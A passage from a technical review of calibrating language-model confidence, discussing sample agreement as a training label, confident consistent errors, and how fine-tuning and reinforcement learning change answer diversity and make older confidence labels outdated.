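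The label 0.6 is far too low here for the most common answer, but exactly right for one answer sampled at random, which has a 60% chance of being correct. For direct answers, agreement is the right label for the most common answer and too high for a random sample. If a calibrated model has an agreement of 0.7 on a group of questions, its most common answer is right on 70% of them, but a random sample is right only 49% to 58% of the time. (The lower figure is 0.7 × 0.7. The upper one adds 0.3 × 0.3, for the case where all the minority samples are right whenever the majority is wrong.) A student trained on raw agreement should therefore learn to give the source's most common answer, as in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues. The theory doesn't cover labels for rarer answers, such as "Lyon (low confidence)", since Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration of every possible answer too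 much to expect.

### Can a model foresee its own answers?

The theory's main condition is testable without an answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question and reduced each one to its final result. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to produce those results straight from the question. When the original answers came from a chain of thought, the adapter had to skip the reasoning and guess where it would lead. On 2,000 new questions, they measured

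gap = (average loss of the adapter) − (semantic entropy of the original model).

The gap between the loss and the entropy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the adapter's distribution matches the original model's. If the original model gives Paris, Lyon and Rome probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the adapter predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.94, the entropy is 0.90 and the gap is 0.04.

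They ran the test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model with all three styles of answer, which gives 15 cases. Models with a small gap were also well calibrated. The gap and the calibration error were both large in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. Fifteen cases from one model family and one dataset are not many, and most of the contrast comes from the chain-of-thought cases, which differ from the others in more than predictability. The smallest model's result is perhaps more interesting because it did not use a chain of thought.

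The adapter learns from a model's repeated answers, as a student does, so the test suggests where confidence training should work. If a base model can predict its answers, the adapter can learn from the question how far the samples will agree, and that agreement is also a good label. Phillips and colleagues' network depends on this condition because it predicts the spread of answers before any answer exists. If the model reaches the answer only by reasoning, agreement is much harder to predict from the question alone.

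A student that states its confidence after reasoning is better placed because it can use its own chain of thought. But it has only one chain and must estimate whether others would have reached the same answer. The predictor of Zollo and colleagues faces the same problem with reasoning models, and it achieved somewhat more than half of the gain from full sampling, so the signal is hard but not impossible to learn in such cases. A student's task is also easier than the adapter's in one respect, because it has to learn a single number rather than a whole distribution. All this is an inference from the theory, as Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated confidence.

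### Agreement on a wrong answer

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident mistakes. Among 1,000 questions with an agreement of 0.9, its most common answer is wrong on 100. Those 100 have the same agreement as the other 900, so agreement doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once when asked for the capital of Australia. Its agreement is 0.9 and its semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. The label error, a − p_source, is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. A student that learns this label perfectly will write "Sydney, 90%". Correcting agreement for average accuracy would lower the labels of true answers just as much. Taking more samples wouldn't help either, because a hundred would give about ninety Sydneys.

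A base model can make this mistake without violating the theory, because cross-entropy rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If nine out of ten writers say Sydney, the best prediction gives Sydney a 90% probability. The theory predicts calibration only on questions whose accepted answers resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, as a likely exception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so the samples mostly agreed in both cases.

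Shared misconceptions can't be the whole explanation, though. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently answered wrong. They also found that, across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, errors with varying samples became much rarer as models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Consistent errors, which sample agreement misses, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, and Tan and colleagues found that probes also do worse on them.

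The agreement counts depend on the sampling temperature, which was set to 0.5. Lower temperatures exaggerate the model's preferences. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, it comes up 94% of the time at temperature 0.5, and the chance that 15 samples all give it rises from about 4% to 40%. An agreement label therefore describes a model at a particular temperature, and labels collected at different temperatures aren't comparable.

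But consistent errors are also common at temperature 1. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89, but its majority answer was right 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini had lower average agreement (0.82) but was right slightly more often (52%). Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

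On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, so these errors were not bad luck in sampling. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement was just a preference for a certain position in the list. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version, but a smaller rerun with a known version gave the same agreement and accuracy for GPT-4.1.

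Reasoning reduces such errors without making agreement a better guide to those that remain. In Ding's data, asking GPT-4.1-mini to reason first lowered the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, which keeps the weights the same. The measure was the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same wrong answer:

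C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number that give the wrong answer a. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning raised C from 0.38 to 0.51. It rose in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark, and still rose in nine out of nine when Althoubi kept only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice.

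Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which most samples were wrong from 37% to 14%. Agreement remained a good way to rank answers, though the smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks. The base models showed a different pattern, with weak majorities and scattered wrong chains. A reasoning model makes fewer errors, but a larger proportion of them resemble the Sydney case.

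### Labels that look at the wrong answers

One response is to grade the samples and also record how the wrong ones are spread. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, propose such a label, CogConf. Let s be the share of right samples, u the share of samples that say "I don't know", and H the entropy of the wrong answers divided by ln N, where N is the number of samples. Then

CogConf = 0.25 · (1 − u) · (1 − H) if s = 0,
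CogConf = s + 0.25 · (1 − s) · H if s > 0,

and in the second case, H counts "I don't know" as one more kind of wrong answer.

| Ten samples | Agreement | Accuracy | CogConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 9, Sydney 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Sydney 9, Canberra 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Sydney 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Canberra 4, Sydney 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Canberra 4, six other cities once each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
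| Ten different wrong cities | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

CogConf works best in the two cases with four Canberras. Accuracy is 0.4 in both, but CogConf is higher when the other six answers are scattered and Canberra wins the vote than when Canberra loses to Sydney. If the one right sample out of ten changes to Sydney, making the answers unanimous, the label rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Li and colleagues intend this, because they want the label to reflect how strongly the model holds a false belief. But a probability of being right should not rise when the last right answer disappears, and 0.25 is low for a belief the model expresses in every sample. The formula mixes two of the senses of knowledge distinguished earlier, accuracy and firmness of belief.

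It still worked well as a training target. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for stating a confidence close to the label and adding a reward for correct answers. The results are averages over TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Training label | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
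|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 0.265 | 0.594 | 0.273 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.115 | 0.620 | 0.154 | 0.656 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.148 | 0.702 |
| CogConf | 0.075 | 0.642 | 0.078 | 0.727 |

Accuracy labels can distinguish a consistent wrong answer (Sydney) from a consistent right one (Canberra), which entropy labels can't do. Yet students trained on accuracy labels ranked their answers better than those trained on entropy labels only for Mistral. Llama's accuracy label had an AUROC of 0.850 for the correctness of the model's final answer, but the student trained on it reached only 0.614. Much of the information an answer key adds to the label is evidently missing from the student's stated confidence.

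Li and colleagues also compared questions the model always got right with questions it always got wrong. On a scale from 0 to 10, the CogConf student was 3.7 points more confident on the first group, compared with 1.2 points for the student trained on accuracy. However, the second group included only questions with widely scattered wrong answers, so the test leaves out the Sydney case, to which CogConf assigns a higher label than scattered errors.

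*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes changing the model instead of the label. Its method rewards correct answers and adds a second reward that encourages samples to agree consistently on right answers but not on wrong ones. Agreement labels collected after this training should contain fewer confident errors, but earlier labels would no longer describe the model.

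## How do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change knowledge and sample agreement?

Further training can change a model's answers in at least four ways, each of which causes a different error in an old confidence label. The values in the table are invented. The last column is the old agreement label minus the model's accuracy after further training, so a positive number means the label is now too high.

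| Change | Accuracy before and after | Agreement before and after | Error of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gains a fact | 0 → 0.9 | 0.3 → 0.9 | −0.6 |
| The model forgets a fact | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 0.4 | +0.7 |
| Answers become more uniform but no more accurate | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.6 → 1.0 | +0.1 |
| A fact becomes easier to retrieve | 0.2 → 0.9 | 0.5 → 0.9 | −0.4 |

The label is too low for a fact the model has gained and too high for one it has forgotten. When a fact has become easier to retrieve, the label also belongs to a different answer. The source gave the right answer in two of ten samples but the same wrong answer in five, so the label of 0.5 was for the wrong answer. After training, facts the model gained look the same as facts that became easier to retrieve. Only the source's samples can separate them, and only imperfectly, because a right answer missing from ten samples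 might appear in a thousand.

The values for uniform answers are averages over a group of questions. The right answer leads six samples to four on half of the questions and trails four to six on the other half. Training then makes the model give its favourite answer every time, so it is right on half of the questions. The old label of 0.6 overestimates this accuracy by 0.1, whereas a new label of 1.0 would overestimate it by 0.5. Collecting new agreement labels would therefore make the model's confidence worse here, unless someone also corrected the labels against graded answers.

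### Facts gained and forgotten in fine-tuning

One fine-tuning run can both add and remove knowledge. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 fictional authors. Its accuracy on new multiple-choice questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. Since these authors are invented, the first figure must come from guessing and elimination. The model's accuracy fell by 19.6 points on MMLU and by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA.

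Neither test is about the fictional authors, so a developer can't find the out-of-date labels just by looking for questions on the fine-tuning topic. Part of the loss may come from worse instruction following rather than missing facts. Llama-3-8B, which learned the new facts equally well, lost only 3.6 points on MMLU but 21.7 on a test of instruction following.

The amount of forgetting also depends on how the training is run. Prashant and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the forgetting in step i is at most about

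C · η_i · √L_i,

where η_i is the learning rate (which sets the size of the step), L_i is the current training loss and C is a constant. Unfamiliar facts start with a high loss, so the early steps can do the most damage. Their remedy makes the learning rate proportional to 1/√L_i. With it, the model learned the new facts almost as well (83.3%) but lost only 0.8 points on MMLU and 2.6 on TruthfulQA. Two students with the same source and the same fine-tuning data can therefore need quite different corrections to their labels.

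Prashant and colleagues also had the model state its confidence on TruthfulQA. Its Brier score worsened by 14.7 points out of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning and by 9.1 with the adjusted learning rate. If a model stated 95% confidence in every answer before and after fine-tuning, losing 13.9 points of accuracy would worsen the score by 0.139 × (0.95² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.125, or 12.5 points. Most of the decline after ordinary fine-tuning could therefore come from worse answers with unchanged confidence. The same calculation gives only 2.3 points for the adjusted run, so the stated confidence itself must also have worsened there.

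### Confidence measures before and after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 confidence measures on six models and three tasks (translation into Afrikaans, reading comprehension and grade-school maths), for a total of 216 combinations. After supervised fine-tuning, calibration was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly). The paper concludes that one can't predict the direction of the change from the model before fine-tuning.

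"Calibration" here means ranking, not ECE. The study discards answers in order of rising confidence, tracks the average quality of the rest, and computes

PRR = (area for the measure − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order).

This prediction-rejection ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The consistency measures differ from sample agreement because they compare outputs produced under dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

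The study also tracks individual answers, using one probability-based and one consistency-based measure of confidence. Average token probability often rose while the quality of the answer fell, which the paper calls relative overconfidence. BLEU variance, the consistency measure, more often showed relative underconfidence, where confidence fell while quality rose.

There are reasons to doubt the even split and the underconfidence. Some models barely attempted the task before fine-tuning, and when the comparison starts after the first pass through the data instead, only two of the 110 deteriorations are significant. Also, in all 18 pairs of model and task, the change for average token probability is nearly the mirror image of the change for average token entropy, for example +0.626 and −0.638 for BART, an older model, on reading comprehension. High entropy means low confidence, so one would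 expect this pattern if the calculation had treated entropy as confidence without reversing its sign. Improvements in entropy would then count as deteriorations, and the split would partly reflect how many measures rise with confidence and how many fall.

BLEU variance, which normally rises with disagreement, nearly always changes in the same direction as entropy. If its sign also wasn't reversed, the supposed underconfidence would just mean that outputs agreed more as they got better. The changes are large either way, so it still makes sense to recheck any confidence measure after fine-tuning.

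There is also evidence that patterns of confidence set in pretraining persist after fine-tuning. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine data mixtures and then fine-tuned them all on the same instructions. For each benchmark, they correlated the nine models' average confidence before and after fine-tuning. The mean correlation was 0.68 for models with 240 million parameters, and it reached 0.87 for commonsense questions. For models with a billion parameters it was 0.39, although their accuracy carried over better than that of the smaller models.

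A small base model that is unusually confident on a benchmark tends to stay that way, which is a reason to expect old labels to keep some information about whole subjects, at least in small models. But labels apply to individual questions, and questions could swap confidence within a benchmark without changing its average. The persistence was also weaker in the larger of the two model sizes, and both are tiny by current standards.

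### How a correctness reward narrows the answers

The usual algorithm for RLVR, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem, each with a reward r of 1 or 0. In the version that Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, use, attempt k out of K has the advantage

A_k = r_k − (1/K) Σ r_j.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If five of eight attempts correctly answer Paris, each of the five has an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong attempt has −0.625. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and training on that question stops.

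This correctness reward does not encourage a model to preserve its uncertainty. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and its first candidate answer is right on 60% of them and its second on the other 40%. If it samples the two answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time, so the reward favours always giving the first, even though the 60/40 split minimises cross-entropy. This change raises accuracy per sample by eight points and agreement with the majority answer from 0.6 to 1, but the majority answer is still right on 60% of the questions. The old confidence label of 0.6 therefore still matches the majority answer's accuracy, while a new label computed from agreement would be 40 points too high.

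Real models show something similar. *Adapter Thickets* (Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan, 2026) used GRPO to train four instruction-tuned models on 2,000 competition maths problems, then drew 160 samples per problem on five sets of maths and logic puzzles.

| Model | Change in accuracy of one sample | Majority vote before | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% |
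| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Individual samples became more accurate for every model, but voting accuracy fell for three of the four. The sizes of these losses are uncertain because each figure averages three training runs and the runs varied (for Qwen2.5-3B, final voting accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.1 points). Still, the changes during training support the overall pattern. Llama's voting accuracy rose to 58.5% a quarter of the way through and then fell by seven points. Meanwhile, the correlation between its samples' errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46, so the samples increasingly failed on the same problems.

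Williams and colleagues also split the training data among several adapters and pooled their votes. The pooled votes beat the single fully trained adapter in all 16 comparisons, which suggests that the harm comes from training one model for a long time rather than from the reward itself. Agreement labels can therefore become outdated within a single run of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can improve majority voting even as it reduces disagreement among samples. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a true base model, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition. The average number of different final answers among 16 samples fell from 9.4 to 8.0, while majority-vote accuracy rose from about 17% to 26%. Only 10% of the base model's samples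 were correct, so training had many errors to remove, and even the trained model's answers remained far from unanimous.

### Narrowing before reinforcement learning

Much of the loss of variety can happen before RLVR begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. Across 15 tasks, they measured the average distance in meaning between 16 outputs. The next table shows the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

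| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RLVR applied straight to the base model) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model's SFT data came from just two other models, which may be why that stage narrowed its outputs so much. Switching off its reasoning lowered accuracy but didn't restore the variety. Some tasks depart from the averages. On GSM8K, for example, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during RLVR. The tasks also include summaries and stories, where two outputs can differ without disagreeing about any fact.

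Majority voting is a more direct test of disagreement about answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that voting over 16 samples on GSM8K raised accuracy by 24 points for the base model and 22 to 26 points for the RL-Zero models, but only 0.4 points for the Think model, which was already right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model. SFT may therefore matter more than RLVR for a developer who takes labels from the Olmo 3 base model. On TruthfulQA, where samples tend to agree on misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy.

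According to *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), models trained with RLVR also use fewer distinct approaches to maths problems than their base model, even when the training explicitly encourages diversity. Samples may still agree as often as before, since different methods can reach the same answer. But their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because ten samples that use one method can all share its mistake.

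A developer without an answer key can reward agreement itself, by treating the majority answer as correct. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), this training made the average number of different answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B-Base fall steadily towards one. A model trained this way has an agreement near 1 on every question, whether its answers are right or wrong, so its samples no longer provide useful confidence labels. Labels from before the training would at least rank the questions. The paper's own method, which uses softer rewards and hides the final answer from part of the training, kept about as much variety as training on true answers.

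### SFT and RLVR on the same decisions

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models either to answer multiple-choice questions or to judge whether a prompt is safe, and tested each skill on two datasets. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". These are the results for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

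| Test | Starting model: accuracy, ECE | SFT: accuracy, ECE | GRPO: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 78.8%, 0.190 | 79.2%, 0.046 | 86.2%, 0.115 |
| OpenAI Moderation (safety) | 82.2%, 0.162 | 83.7%, 0.035 | 87.8%, 0.122 |
| XSTest (safety) | 74.9%, 0.230 | 76.0%, 0.119 | 79.8%, 0.202 |

Across all three models, GRPO was more accurate than SFT in 11 of 12 comparisons, while SFT had the lower ECE in all 12. GRPO also lowered ECE relative to the starting models, but mostly by improving accuracy. A model that is always nearly certain has an ECE close to its error rate, and the GRPO model's ECE of 0.244 on CommonsenseQA is close to its error rate of 0.263.

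To find the cause, Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 samples per question from the starting models. In 95% to 99.9% of the samples, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, so RLVR had very few less certain attempts to reward. They then replaced the reasoning for each question with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The decision switched in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the decision token only copies the option the reasoning reached and carries no information about whether the reasoning is right.

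This convincingly explains why the token's probability is uninformative, but that probability is a different quantity from sample agreement. If six chains of reasoning ended in B and four in C, agreement would be 0.6 even if every final answer had a probability of 0.99. The comparison also confounds training method with reasoning, since the SFT models answered without reasoning and the GRPO models reasoned first. Earlier results from base models suggest that reasoning first can change calibration on its own. A modified version of GRPO, which pushes the decision token towards equal probabilities when the answer is wrong, reduced the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.244 to 0.160 with no loss of accuracy.

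### New knowledge or sharper preferences?

How far old labels go out of date depends partly on whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only sharpens preferences the base model already had, which is still unsettled. Pure sharpening raises every answer's probability to some power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. The most common answer would stay the same, and a developer who knew α could calculate the new agreement from the old samples. The developer could not predict the effect of new knowledge this way.

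The main evidence for sharpening comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. Zhang and colleagues found that RLVR raised pass@1 on AIME from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 samples the base model scored 61.6% and the RLVR model 61.4%. They cite an earlier study by Yue and colleagues (2025), which found the same pattern and concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce.

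Pass@k is a crude measure, however. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of the successes in 256 attempts may be luck. Equal pass@k scores can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that the later stages of training add little to pass@1 but lower pass@k at large k, so a decline doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the lack of reward on problems that no sample solves, and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome it.

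Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening by sampling whole texts from the base model with α = 4. On MATH-500 this recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR across three pairs of models. On AIME it brought no consistent gain, partly because the sampler left more of the long responses without a final answer. But replacing the base model's top token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90% of the gain on AIME. RLVR seems to change a few token choices in ways that simple sharpening doesn't reproduce. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the base model could never have found those solutions.

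Factual questions suggest a third possibility, that RLVR changes which of its possible answers a model gives most often. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers given without reasoning, and removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training data. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, rose from 30% to 46% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23% to 37% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5-7B. This training could not have supplied the tested facts, so the models must have become better at retrieving facts they already had. Before the training, they could usually produce these facts within 256 samples.

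Training made right answers the most common ones on questions where a wrong answer had been most common before. This isn't sharpening in the sense above, which strengthens whichever answer is already the most common. If it were, a majority vote over the original model's samples should have captured most of the gain, but voting over 32 samples helped only marginally. An old label attached to the previously most common answer is therefore of little use on these questions.

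Ma and Hewitt found a similar improvement in a model that reasons before answering. Training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA raised its accuracy on new TriviaQA questions from 60.1% to 70.0%, with smaller gains on other datasets. Under strict string matching, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6%, mostly because the answers were formatted more tidily.

A model's samples from before training give some indication of which facts will become easier to retrieve. Yang and colleagues took the questions that a model got wrong before training and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples. After training, the model correctly answered about 84% of the questions where the right answer had appeared at least 65 times, about 52% where it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6% to 13% where it had never appeared. A developer could use these rates to correct the old confidence labels on average.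 But among questions where the right answer made up roughly a tenth of the samples, the count alone doesn't distinguish the roughly half that the model answered correctly after training from the rest.

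## Does a trained model read its own state or recognise hard questions?

A student can learn to give good confidence estimates in two ways. It may read its own state, meaning how concentrated its answers to a question are, and state high confidence when it puts most of its probability on one answer, such as Paris. Or it may recognise the type of question. If the source model's answers agreed on capital cities and scattered on medieval battles, the student can learn to state high confidence for any capital and low confidence for any battle, however concentrated its own answers are.

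A student could state how much its sampled answers currently agree, or it could repeat the label it learned for each question. Straight after training, an ordinary test would give both kinds of student about the same score, because a student's answers still vary on much the same questions as the source's did. The difference shows when later training changes what the students know. The next table compares the two under the four invented changes from the previous section.

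| Later change | Accuracy now | Confidence if it reads its state | Confidence if it recognises the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gains a fact | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The model forgets a fact | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Answers become more uniform but no more accurate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A fact becomes easier to retrieve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In three of the rows, the student that reads its state has confidence much closer to its accuracy. But when training only makes the answers more uniform, the old label predicts accuracy better. So a student can read its own state correctly and still be badly calibrated. Real students may also use one method for some questions and the other for the rest.

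### Two signals in ten models

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for both signals in ten open-weight models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro with four or ten options, medical exam questions from MedMCQA, and computer-generated sums such as 48213 × 87, also with four or ten options. The models answered without reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could compute everything from the probabilities of the options instead of sampling. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. Output consistency is

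consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy over the M options. It is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when the model has no preference.

They then added a LoRA adapter and a linear probe to each model and trained both to predict its accuracy from the question and the options, before any answer. For testing, they held out whole topics, such as philosophy, ophthalmology and multiplication by a single digit. On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. (The first figure comes from percentages that the untrained models wrote and the second from the probe, so the change of format may explain part of the rise.)

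Confidence often followed consistency, even though the training target was accuracy. Consistency and accuracy differ most on confident errors. If a model puts a probability of 0.9 on one of four options and spreads the rest evenly, its consistency is 0.69 whether or not that option is right, but its accuracy is 0.9 if the option is right and 0.03 if it is wrong. If the model has no preference, its consistency is 0 and its accuracy is 0.25, so a plot of consistency against accuracy is U-shaped.

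Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence on the medical questions followed the same U-shaped curve. It was about right where the model reliably chose the correct option, slightly too low in the middle, and far too high where the model reliably chose a wrong one. It never fell below the chance level of 25%, though accuracy often did. Confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

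On the four-option sums, the same model's confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy but only 0.84 with consistency. The group as a whole showed the same split between subjects. On average, confidence's correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than its correlation with consistency on the science and medical questions, and 0.27 higher on the sums.

Yax and colleagues suspected that the sums were different because the held-out topic was so close to the training topics. A model trained on 4821 + 7 and 4821 × 73 has seen questions very similar to 4821 × 7, whereas training on economics and physics helps little with philosophy. So they tested every trained model on all five test sets. When models were trained on sums, their confidence followed accuracy on sums (+0.23) but consistency on science and medicine (−0.14). When they were trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on every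 test set, including sums (−0.13). Across individual questions, the further a question was from the 100 most similar training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49).

Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. With more training, it came to match accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but in science and medicine this didn't carry over to the held-out topics. That later stage looks like memorising labels, so out-of-date labels would presumably do the most harm when a model trains for a long time on the same questions.

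A probe at the end of the network might pick up consistency from the output probabilities computed there. To check this, Yax and colleagues repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy dropped to 0.55, but confidence on science and medicine still tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, by about the same margin (−0.13), so the consistency signal evidently does not come from the output probabilities. On sums, the margin in favour of accuracy fell from +0.27 to +0.02.

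### First person and third person

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency a form of first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state that is available for any question. They liken tracking accuracy to third-person metacognition, because the model has learned how well it does on certain topics, as an outside observer could from its record. That record is of little use on unfamiliar topics. On this account, the consistency signal transfers to new subjects but misses confident errors.

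The third-person part is well supported. The first-person part is less certain, because any predictor that can't detect confident errors will seem to follow consistency. At best, it can predict the average accuracy on questions where the model is about equally consistent. It could do this by reading the answer distribution, or by judging from the wording how hard a question looks and how much the model's answers are likely to vary. The transfer from sums to medicine counts against the model having merely learned which types of question are hard, since it can't learn from sums which medical topics are hard. But it may have learned to judge difficulty in general during pretraining. The study would need a comparison with a second model to rule that out, and it doesn't include one.

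The study has a more basic limit when applied to the problem of out-of-date labels. Training minimises the difference between the adapted network's confidence and the accuracy of the original model, whose weights stay frozen. The adapted network can no longer answer questions, so it has no knowledge of its own that could drift away from the original model's. The experiment therefore can't show whether, after further fine-tuning, the same confidence signal would follow the adapted network's new knowledge or keep describing the original model.

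### Can an outsider predict the same errors?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the probability that they knew the answer to a trivia question. The label was the share of right answers among 30 samples. To find out whether the predictions reflected self-knowledge or just the difficulty of the question, they took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data, and looked at the questions that only one of them got right.

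| | Only A is right (650 questions) | Only B is right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| A's average confidence | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's average confidence | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the group of questions it got right itself, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If confidence reflected only difficulty, both models should have been more confident on the same group, so confidence also reflected a little that was specific to each model. Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model on the other's labels. B predicted what A knew as well as A did (an AUROC of 0.863 for both), while A predicted what B knew slightly less well than B did (0.846 against 0.872).

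In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that Mistral models were often better than LLaMA models at predicting whether LLaMA's answers were right. They also trained a predictor on questions paired with incorrect answers, so that it could learn only from the questions. This predictor did about as well as a probe, though much worse than a predictor trained on the original answers.

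Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B learn to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, which the researchers attributed to its greater knowledge of the subjects. When they saw only the questions, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These two figures are limited evidence, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU right and a predictor that always expected success would do just as well.

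In their other main experiment, which is more informative, they trained a single small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. This general predictor judged Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. It also beat a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini at judging that model's answers (0.876 against 0.853), although Phi-3-mini was not among the eight. The general predictor had eight times as many training examples, and it read the answers, so it could check them against its own knowledge. Any private access Qwen3-8B has to its own state helped less than these advantages.

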